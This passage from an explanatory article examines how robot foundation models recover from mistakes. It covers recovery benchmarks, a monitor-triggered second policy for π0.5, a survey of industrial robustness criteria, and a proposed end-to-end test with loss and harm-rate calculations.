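Only the second policy is realistic, because a real robot can retrace its movements, but doing so won't make a fallen carton stand up again. It still raised success by 11 points when an alarm triggered it. Waiting for the alarm worked slightly better than intervening at once, possibly because π0.5 could solve some situations by itself. In a smaller test, a person who immediately took control of the arm succeeded in 82% of 50 situations, so some are hard even for people.

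This is good evidence that a monitor and a second policy can help π0.5 after a mistake. It doesn't show how they would affect ordinary work, because the monitor started only after something had gone wrong. A similar monitor for RoboTwin wrongly flagged about 13% of images from before the mistake, and a single alarm triggers the response.

### What developers report about error handling

The benchmarks cover about a dozen policies. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assesses the published descriptions of 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use. Four of these criteria concern error handling: whether the system can start a recovery or move to a safe state, keep working when a sensor partly fails, match its response to the severity of a fault, and switch to another sensor or output when one stops working.

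Those four error-handling criteria belong to a group of 14 on robustness and reliability. About 17% of the models, or 56, met at least one of the 14, so at most 56 met any of the four. Among related criteria, the survey's rates imply that 14 models met the one for coping with varied surroundings, and that one model met the one for continuously checking safety and reacting immediately. Adapting partway through a task was more common, with 49 models meeting that criterion.

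A language model made these judgements from the papers, with instructions to reject anything they didn't clearly support. On three papers that an expert also assessed, it missed 22.6% of the criteria the expert considered met, so Kube and colleagues regard their totals as cautious. It also accepted 1.9% of the criteria the expert rejected, which matters when so few models pass. The survey measures what developers document, so it can overlook a robot that recovers well and credit a recovery feature that rarely works.

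### What the recovery tests leave out

A robot can pass either benchmark while behaving in ways its owner would find unacceptable. If it breaks a glass on the way to picking up a bowl, the attempt still counts as a success as long as the bowl ends up in the right place. Recovery time doesn't affect the result either, provided the robot finishes within the limit. And since every attempt starts after a failure, neither recovery rate reflects the downside of interrupting a robot that was doing fine.

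Both teams selected situations in which the task could still be completed, so a robot that fell back safely by putting everything down and calling for help would score zero. This scoring is reasonable for measuring recovery, but it would penalise the household robot for waiting when a power cut had darkened the whole house.

The benchmarks also don't change the conditions around the robot during a task. They test recovery from misplaced arms and objects, in scenes the cameras can see. An older benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, varies the lighting, camera position and other conditions, but sets them before the robot starts. Li and colleagues compared published LIBERO-Plus results with their own recovery results. Cosmos-Policy scored 82.2% under the altered conditions and Fast-WAM 51.5%, yet Fast-WAM recovered from mistakes slightly more often. Coping with unfamiliar conditions and correcting a mistake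 appear to be different abilities, so a good recovery score is little evidence that a robot could deal with a dark kitchen.

### A test of the whole chain

A better test would start before anything went wrong and include the detector, the method of choosing a response, and the response itself. Most runs would be ordinary. The rest would contain the robot's own mistakes, failed sensors, changes in the world, or harmless novelties such as a repainted wall. The right outcome would be to finish the task in some of these runs and to stop safely in others.

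With the replay method, a simulator could repeat the household robot's movements until the robot reached the kitchen doorway, then switch off the light. Researchers could test several systems from that same point, along with the same robot with its alarm turned off. If the robot without an alarm usually finished the task safely, the intervention was unnecessary.

For each run, the testers would record whether the alarm came in time, which response the robot chose, and whether it carried the response out. They would also record any damage, the time lost, how much help people gave, and whether the run ended in a completed task or a safe stop. The first three records would show which stage to improve, and the rest would show whether the whole system was worth having.

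Recovery rates alone could favour the wrong system. Suppose two robots each face 100 problems.

| | Recovers | Stops safely | Causes damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| Robot B | 65 | 20 | 15 |

Robot B recovers more often. But if a safe stop has a loss of 5 and damage has a loss of M, the total losses are 200 + 5M for robot A and 100 + 15M for robot B, so robot B is better only if M is below 10. If robot B also interrupts 90 more ordinary runs than robot A, with a loss of 1 each, it is better only if M is below 1, which would make damage less serious than abandoning a delivery.

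Rare harm would be the hardest part to measure. If a robot recovers n times without causing harm, the true harm rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one recovery in 1,000 causes harm would therefore take about 3,000 recoveries without an accident. A simulator can run that many, but it may leave out the wet floor or loose cup handle that causes an accident in a real kitchen. Testers would also need real robots, at least to check that recoveries fail in the same ways as they do in simulation.
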